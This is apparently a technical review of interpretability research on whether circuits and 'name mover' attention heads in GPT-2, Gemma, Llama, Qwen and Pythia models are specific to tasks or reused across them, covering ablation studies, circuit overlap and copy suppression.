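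They then set a circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. Removing a circuit found with EAP-IG lowered accuracy far more than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs, so these circuits matter by the usual standard. The extra loss averaged 56% of the model's normal accuracy.

The specificity test compares that damage with the damage from removing the other tasks' circuits. If removing the IOI circuit lowered IOI accuracy by 60 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowered it by 58 points on average, the specificity gap would be 2 points. The table gives the average gap over the six tasks, in percentage points.

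| Model | Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs, RelP | Single MLP neurons, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 |
| Average | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 |

For circuits of heads and MLPs, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. The result hardly changed when Li and Subramani replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros. The RelP figures are harder to interpret because removing a RelP circuit did only slightly more damage than removing a random set, so little of the damage could have been specific to a task.

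Changing the method altered the list of components more than changing the task did. Under EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a similarity of only 0.23. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found disagreement between methods in Pythia models, where the circuits from EAP-IG and another automated search had similarities of 0.28 to 0.60.

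Arguments from overlap are weaker because a circuit depends partly on the method used to find it. If the circuits for two tasks were found with different methods, we should expect low overlap even when the model uses the same heads for both. If they were found with the same method, the overlap includes whatever components that method tends to select on any task. A component that every task needs will appear in both circuits, but this isn't evidence that the two tasks share an algorithm.

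*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (October 2026) reports more specific circuits. Arithmetic and linguistic circuits overlapped little, a pattern that generally held across five models, and circuits from one group did poorly on tasks from the other. The two results may be compatible, because the tests differ. Li and Subramani removed a circuit to see whether a second task needs some of the same parts, while the October study ran a circuit alone, which tests whether it has everything the second task needs. If all tasks depend on the same MLP, removing a circuit that contains it would damage all of them, even if no circuit could perform another's task alone. The October study also used smaller circuits, mainly the top 2.5%, which leave less room for general-purpose components.

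### How far this bears on name movers

The overlaps that Li and Subramani measured come largely from MLPs. The extreme case is Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 MLP blocks among its 234 components. A circuit with 10% of the components contains about 23 of them, and nearly all of those that EAP-IG selected were MLPs. With only 26 MLPs to choose from, the circuits for different tasks were almost certain to be alike, and those for IOI and Boolean logic were identical. At the 10% cutoff, the two Gemma models had average overlaps of 83% and 88%. At cutoffs of 5% and 30%, no model's average exceeded 62%.

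Attention heads overlap much less than MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the published sizes imply that the IOI circuit has about 39 heads and 21 MLP blocks. Three of those heads and 14 of those MLP blocks belong to all six task circuits, which is fewer than a tenth of the heads and about two-thirds of the MLP blocks.

Li and Subramani looked at where the three heads attend from the final position. Head 4.10 gives 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text and probably does little. Head 9.21 divides its attention between that marker and the rest of the prompt, and in multiple-choice questions it favors the answer labels. Head 15.18 gives 47% of its attention to the names on IOI, 47% to the truth values on Boolean logic and 34% to the digits on addition. It could be a general mover, but copying a digit from "47 + 63" would not give the sum, so the head may well supply information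 that later components use. Li and Subramani did not measure what it writes, or whether it favors the right name on IOI.

They cite the 78% overlap among results that others have read as evidence of a shared algorithm, and object that a shared component may be one that every task needs. This is a fair objection to the percentage, but it has less force against the other evidence for a shared algorithm in GPT-2 Medium. Merullo and colleagues compared only heads, so general-purpose MLPs cannot have inflated their figure. They also showed that the same heads attend to candidate answers and promote them on both tasks, and that inhibition steers the movers on colors much as it does on names. The circuits behind the specificity gaps in the table all contained MLPs, so those gaps do not show whether a circuit of heads alone would be specific to its task.

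They also offer a more favorable reading of their results. Training may push models to develop general operations, such as retrieving a word from the context, that support many behaviors and help models handle new tasks. A low specificity gap would then be a sign of efficient reuse, and the shared components would be worth studying for their own sake. The ablation results fit both this reading and the less interesting one, in which the shared parts only do basic processing.

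The size of the units makes it hard to decide between the two. One attention head can carry many different signals, so two tasks could use the same head for different purposes. Single neurons are far more specific, as the table shows, but the important ones vary so much between prompts that a task's circuit typically covers only about 4% of those important on any one prompt. Under the same method, circuits of heads and MLPs typically cover 89%.

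Li and Subramani also studied Gemma 2 2B on IOI using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activity into more interpretable parts called features. When they removed 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts, the model still got every answer right. Removing each prompt's own most important features instead sharply lowered the probability of the right name. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A circuit can therefore use the same heads across prompts even though the content inside those heads varies.

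Circuits can also become less consistent as a model trains. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through about 4 trillion tokens of training and measured the share of each prompt's circuit made up of components that recur on at least 95% of the task's prompts. In the first 32 billion tokens, this share was between 44% and 67%, depending on the task. For most of the later training, it was between 19% and 26% on IOI and lower on the other tasks. It fell to 7% on IOI after a short final stage on selected data. On several tasks the model was close to guessing for most of training, so its early consistency may not mean much. On IOI, however, removing a larger version of the circuit clearly hurt performance from 9 billion tokens until that final stage. Because the circuits become less well defined, an overlap calculated at one checkpoint may not hold at another.

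### One mechanism that looks like several

A low overlap can also mislead. In June 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues described "phantom specialization", in which circuits look different but perform the same computation. They kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt listed five random words, a target word and ten distractors, then repeated the first five words, and the model had to supply the target.

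An automated search removed connections one at a time as long as the model's output barely changed. It covered five Pythia models and five conditions: four groups of words, from rare to common, and a mixture of all four. The search ran three times for each model and condition, with newly sampled words each time, and produced 75 circuits.

| Model | Similarity, same word group | Similarity, different word groups | Accuracy gain, same group | Accuracy gain, other groups |
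|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for different groups of words had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.37, but repeating the search on the same group gave a similarity of 0.39. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from the search, and the low similarity is little evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. When several connections can do the same job, the search can drop any one of them without much effect, and small differences in the prompts determine which ones it keeps.

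The last two columns come from a test of what the differences between the circuits do. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions share, then added further connections from one group's circuit. The added connections helped on the other groups' words 81% to 97% as much as on that group's own, whereas specialized connections should have helped mainly on their own group's words.

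The test is less demanding than the researchers' description suggests. They describe the added connections as unique to one group, but the gains equal the whole difference between the shared core and the full circuit, and the researchers report elsewhere that connections unique to one group add almost nothing. The added connections therefore probably include many that several groups share, which would help on all of those groups. Two other results support the conclusion without relying on this test. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuits. When the researchers replaced the residual stream at the final position with one from a prompt with rarer or more common words, the model gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

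Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their method can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task where the first token determines which of two rules applies: copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorized pairing. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits from repeated searches on the same rule had a similarity of 0.79, while circuits for different rules had a similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The overlap of 0.37 in Pythia therefore meant something quite different from the 0.21 in these small models, and a transfer test was needed to show this.

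For the same reason, the lack of overlap between GPT-2 XL's strongest heads for names and its strongest heads for colors is weak evidence against reuse.

The result also depends on whether researchers compare heads or connections. Two circuits can contain the same heads but link them differently, so connections usually overlap less. Rai and colleagues compared the connections in circuits for variants of a single task and found average similarities between 0.30 and 0.66. The 78% overlap for names and colors counts heads, so it isn't directly comparable to these figures. Tests of heads can also overstate a circuit's performance. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the components in the shared core, instead of only those the search had selected, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points.

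### Evidence that would establish reuse of a head

A convincing case needs suitable controls, as in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (October 2026). The researchers chose eight heads in Pythia-410M using only prompts made of repeated symbols, then removed those heads and tested the model on a task in ordinary language. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Removing eight heads chosen on the language task itself lowered accuracy by 15.2 points, a rough guide to the largest effect to expect.

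Here, the heads chosen on one task also mattered on the other. Keeping the set fixed is important because a new search on the second task could find a good set that shares few heads with the first. Such a result would show only that the search method works on both tasks.

However, controls cannot establish what the heads do. The shared heads in that study might only help produce the words "yes" and "no", and another experiment in the study shows that this is a serious possibility. When the researchers kept the symbolic prompts but changed the answer words, the heads chosen for "various" and "successful" had a similarity of 0.61 with those chosen for "yes" and "no", but only 0.24 with those chosen for "cat" and "dog". The heads that a search selects can evidently depend a good deal on the form of the answer.

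To show that a mover head is reused, researchers have to show that it plays the same role on both tasks. The head should attend to the right word more than to the alternatives, and its output should raise that word's score. The best evidence of this kind is for head 15.14 of GPT-2 Medium, although the mover heads often fail to single out the right color.

The third requirement is an intervention whose effect researchers can predict from the first task. The repair of the color circuit nearly meets this requirement. The inhibition signal made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colors, as expected from the IOI circuit, but the experiment had no control with random heads.

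Researchers could address Li and Subramani's objection directly by removing the five main movers of GPT-2 Medium together and measuring the damage on several tasks. If these are copying heads, performance should fall most on names and colors, somewhat less on capitals, and only a little on greater-than, where late MLPs do most of the computation. If performance fell equally on all four tasks, the movers would look more like general-purpose components. Merullo and colleagues did not report such a test. Anyone who runs it will have to check for backup heads like those in GPT-2 Small.

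## Is "name mover" the right name for what these heads do?

The name is accurate for indirect object identification (IOI) but too narrow as a general description. Some of these heads also copy colors or letters, and one backup name mover also has a function that involves no copying. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the name movers' effect on ordinary text comes from copying names. Researchers made a similar measurement for head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, once called a "negative name mover", and renamed it as a result.

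### More than names, and more than moving

In 2024, Tigges and colleagues described name moving as specific to tasks like IOI, and wrote that the heads' behavior across all text had "not yet been characterized". The color results from GPT-2 Medium had already shown that "name" was too narrow for some movers, and a study of the heads' weights also suggests this.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, looked for a head's functions without running the model. They multiplied the head's output-value matrix by the model's embedding and unembedding matrices to score every pair of tokens. A high score for (France, Paris) means the head promotes "Paris" when it attends to "France". They then took lists of pairs that express a relation, and counted a head as carrying out the relation if, for at least 15% of the pairs, the second token was among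 the head's top-scoring tokens for the first.

Name copying in GPT-2 required the name itself to be the top token, which is stricter than the copy score's top five. But the 15% threshold is far below the 95% that the original name movers reached on the copy score.

The method recognized all the name movers of GPT-2 Small as name copiers. It also found other functions in every previously identified head, and 25 more heads in GPT-2 Small that perform similar operations but that earlier studies had not reported. The name movers' weights therefore support more than copying names, and other heads can copy names too. Like the copy score, the method ignores where a head attends, so a head may rarely perform some of these functions. *Copying Before Suppression* also cautions that a head's decoded output can look like copying even if the decoded part does not cause the behavior.

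One of Elhelo and Geva's results supports the narrow name. When they removed the name-copying heads of Pythia-12B, accuracy fell from 100% to 24% on a name-copying task but stayed about the same on other tasks (90% before, 92% after). However, they chose the other tasks so that fewer than 15% of the removed heads also served them. The result shows that name copying is separable from some tasks, but they excluded the tasks most likely to use the same heads.

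"Mover" can also be too simple, because some of these heads transform what they read. When GPT-2 Medium names a capital, several of its mover heads attend to "France" and promote "Paris". Elhelo and Geva's method recognized the model's capital heads starting from the plain token for "France", before any MLP has processed it, so part of the link from country to capital must be in the heads' own weights. The heads also depend on earlier MLPs to promote "Paris", but this doesn't mean that the MLPs store the capital at "France" and the heads only read it out. The MLPs could instead strengthen or reshape what the heads then convert into a city.

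"Mover" also leaves out how a head chooses its source. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* treats copying as two operations, selecting a source and transferring its content. On IOI, the selection depends partly on the wording of the prompts. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that the position signal that eventually steers the name movers mostly records whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and".

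They tested this by replacing the outputs of the attention heads in layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with their outputs on altered prompts. When the altered prompts had different names and extra filler text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", the model retained 93% of its logit difference, compared with a baseline that set these outputs to zero. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%. Ordinary text often mentions two people without an "and" between them, so the name movers would need some other signal for which name to copy.

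### Head 19.15 and the color brown

Even on a task where "mover" fits, the label can omit part of a head's behavior. Head 19.15 of GPT-2 Medium copies names, copies colors and helps name capitals, so it is one of the best candidates for a general mover. On the color task, however, it copies "brown" too readily, even from the worked example, whose colors the other movers largely ignore. Merullo and colleagues report seeing this in almost no other head.

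If the colors were drawn evenly, this bias could cause at most about half of the model's 504 errors. Each prompt uses three of eight colors, so brown would be one of the two wrong candidates in about 250 of the 1,000 prompts.

A mover is supposed to copy what other heads direct it to, which gives no reason to expect it to attend to one color more than another. The bias is in how the head selects what to copy, which "mover" does not describe and the copy score does not measure. The copy score could also miss a bias in what a head writes, because a head could promote one name far more strongly than the rest and still score 100%. Merullo and colleagues found the bias because the task used only eight colors and they plotted each one separately. With 100 first names, a similar preference for one name would be much easier to overlook.

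### How "negative name mover" became "copy suppression"

On IOI, heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 Small attend to the right name and lower its score. Wang and colleagues therefore called them negative name movers, but it was unclear why a model would learn to do this. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, October 2023) explained head 10.7 by studying it on ordinary web text.

They describe its behavior in three steps, using the phrase "All's fair in love and":

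1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, here "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends from the current position back to that word.
3. It lowers the word's logit, which makes other continuations, such as "war", more probable.

On IOI, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the prompt, so head 10.7 lowers its score. The head would do the same to any word from the prompt that the model was about to predict. This hurts performance on IOI only because the copied word is the right answer.

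McDougall and colleagues first checked the head's weights. They simulated full attention to a single token and found that, for 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. They then simulated a position where the model was predicting a particular token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head's attention score was highest for an earlier copy of that token.

McDougall and colleagues next tested the head on OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's web training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head had its greatest effect, which account for half of its total benefit to the model. In 80% of the samples, all three steps occurred: a word from the context was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, the head gave that word its highest or second-highest attention, and the word was among the ten that the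 head suppressed most.

These samples cover only predictions where the head matters a great deal. To cover all of the text, the researchers built a reduced version of head 10.7 that could do nothing except suppress copies. From each earlier token's contribution, they kept only the part that lowers that same token's logit. They also kept contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. They then measured

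effect explained = 1 − D(reduced) / D(removed)

where D is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predicted probabilities move from their original values. D(removed) is the change when the head's whole direct effect is replaced with an average, and D(reduced) is the change when the reduced version takes its place. If removing the head gives a divergence of 0.10 and the reduced version gives 0.02, the reduced version preserves 80% of the effect.

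The result for head 10.7 was 76.9% overall and 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where removing the head had the largest effect. Limiting only what the head writes preserved 81.1%, and limiting only which tokens it reads preserved 95.2%.

The reduced version still uses the head's real attention to the tokens that remain, so the 76.9% figure does not test any explanation of how strongly the head attends to them. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge they cannot predict exactly when the head will suppress a word or by how much. The figure also covers only the head's direct effect on the output, though this accounts for most of the head's effect on the model's accuracy.

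Copy suppression also explains results that the old name did not. When researchers ablate GPT-2 Small's name movers, the model keeps most of its preference for "Mary", partly because the negative heads stop suppressing her name. Copy suppression predicts this, because the model no longer predicts "Mary" strongly enough to trigger those heads. McDougall and colleagues found that heads 10.7 and 11.10 account for 39% of the compensation in this setting. Outside this task, on repeated sequences of random tokens, head 10.7 suppressed the correct continuation more than any other head. The researchers concluded that a component that appears to run an algorithm for one task may follow a broader pattern.

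McDougall and colleagues established what head 10.7 does on ordinary text, but not why it forms. The head also makes GPT-2 Small less overconfident, whereas most other heads make it more overconfident. Correcting overconfidence could be the reason such heads form, or a side effect of suppressing indiscriminate copying.

### The name movers on ordinary text

No published study seems to report what share of the effect of name mover heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 on web text comes from copying names, or from copying in general. Several studies have examined parts of the question.

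Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the output of GPT-2 Small's attention layers. Some of the resulting features predict a name from earlier in the text, and *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* calls these "name mover features". The model therefore seems to copy names regularly outside the IOI templates too.

Kissane and colleagues also inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of the model's 144 heads. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads have at least two unrelated roles. This estimate depends on human judgment of a small sample of features, so they confirmed one case without the autoencoders. Head 10.2, one of the eight backup name movers, appeared to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also to predict the random-looking characters at the end of shortened web links. They built test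 prompts for each role and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Ablating head 10.2 reduced performance the most on both sets of prompts.

Copying digits fits the broader label "mover", but completing a link does not, because the characters are not copied from the prompt. This result is for a backup head, so it does not show that head 9.9 has an equally unrelated second role.

In September 2026, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how much each head depends on context. They first worked out what a head would write if it always behaved in its average way:

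predicted output = Σₜ Â(t) · μ(t)

The variable t runs over the distinct tokens in the text so far. Â(t) is the attention the current token usually gives to token t, rescaled so that the values add up to 1, and μ(t) is the content the head usually reads from t. They averaged the actual and predicted outputs for each current token over about 2 million tokens of OpenWebText. A head's score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two, so a higher score means that general word statistics predict the head less well.

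| Head of GPT-2 Small | Role on IOI | Rank among 144 heads | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 11 | 0.262 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 12 | 0.260 |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | 13 | 0.258 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 18 | 0.248 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 20 | 0.246 |

Five of the 11 regular and backup name movers are in the top 20, compared with 1.5 expected by chance. This is good evidence that they respond to context in ordinary text, but it does not show that they copy names there, because heads with different roles also score high. For example, four of the top five heads carry information about a token's position.

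Adler and colleagues also divided each score into two parts, one for unusual attention and one for unusual content at the attended tokens. Content was the larger part for all five name movers (for head 10.0, 0.17 against 0.08), so the heads seem to pass on what a word has come to represent in its context, not only which word it is. That would be another reason to find "mover" too simple, but the method may exaggerate the content part. It tracks the 1,000 most frequent tokens separately and pools all others, probably including most first names, so the identity of a name like "Justin" would count as unusual content.

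A different approach is to write down a head's attention rule and test it. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write short Python programs that predict from the text alone where a head will attend. They scored each program by dividing the attention that the real and predicted patterns share by the total that either covers. On simple children's stories, the best available programs averaged 69% for the heads of GPT-2 Small.

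A program can score highly without capturing what makes a head useful. Suppose a name mover gives all its attention to the first token at 95 of 100 positions, and at the other five gives 0.6 to a name and 0.4 to the first token. A program that always attends to the first token would score 94% (97/103) and miss every instance of copying. Hayes and colleagues found that programs of roughly this kind approximate many of GPT-2's heads well. The programs also describe only where a head attends, so even a perfect one would not show what the head writes.

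They did test whether the programs could replace the heads' real attention. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average. But they first replaced the heads the programs matched best, and they suspect that many of these were attending to the first token and contributing little. A researcher could test the name movers directly in the same way, by replacing head 9.9's attention with the rule "attend to the name that has appeared only once" and measuring how well the model still predicts ordinary text.

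### When an incomplete label is still useful

One can reply that no short label will cover everything a head does, and that a label is useful if it leads to correct predictions. "Name mover" has done so, since Merullo and colleagues used what was known from IOI to predict how GPT-2 Medium's movers would respond to inhibition on the color task and were largely right. "Copy suppression" is also incomplete, as it leaves about 23% of head 10.7's direct effect unexplained.

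This reply is sound as long as the label comes with the conditions under which researchers tested it. It is weaker when they treat the label as a description of the head in general, for example by assuming that removing a "name mover" will affect only names. The candidate descriptions differ in what they predict:

| Description | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | The head matters mainly when the next word is a name from earlier in the text | Correct on IOI, but some of the same heads also copy colors or letters |
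| Mover | The head promotes whichever token it attends to | Fits names and colors, but not capitals or the web links of head 10.2 |
| Reader of stored content | Changing what earlier layers stored at a word changes the head's output, even if the word stays the same | Fits capitals, but is true of almost any head past the first layer |
| Several unrelated roles | Removing the head also does damage where there is nothing to copy | Confirmed for head 10.2, but apparently untested for 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 |

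The broader descriptions fit more of the evidence partly because they rule out less. "Reader of stored content" is the least likely of the four to be wrong, but also the least informative. "Mover" is probably the best general term at present, because it covers the best-documented cases of reuse and is still specific enough that evidence could disprove it. "Name mover" remains a good name for a head's role within the IOI circuit.

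The method used on head 10.7 could show whether "name mover" or "mover" is the better name for head 9.9. Researchers would keep only the part of head 9.9's output that raises the logits of the tokens it attends to, and measure how much of its effect on web text remains. For head 10.7, restricting only the output preserved 81.1% of the effect. A similar result for head 9.9 would support "mover", and repeating the test with only names allowed through would show how much of the copying involves names. Head 9.9's attention would be harder to explain, because a name mover's target depends on signals from other heads, and those signals change from one task to the next. Head 10.7 follows a fairly simple rule, attending to whatever the model is about to repeat.
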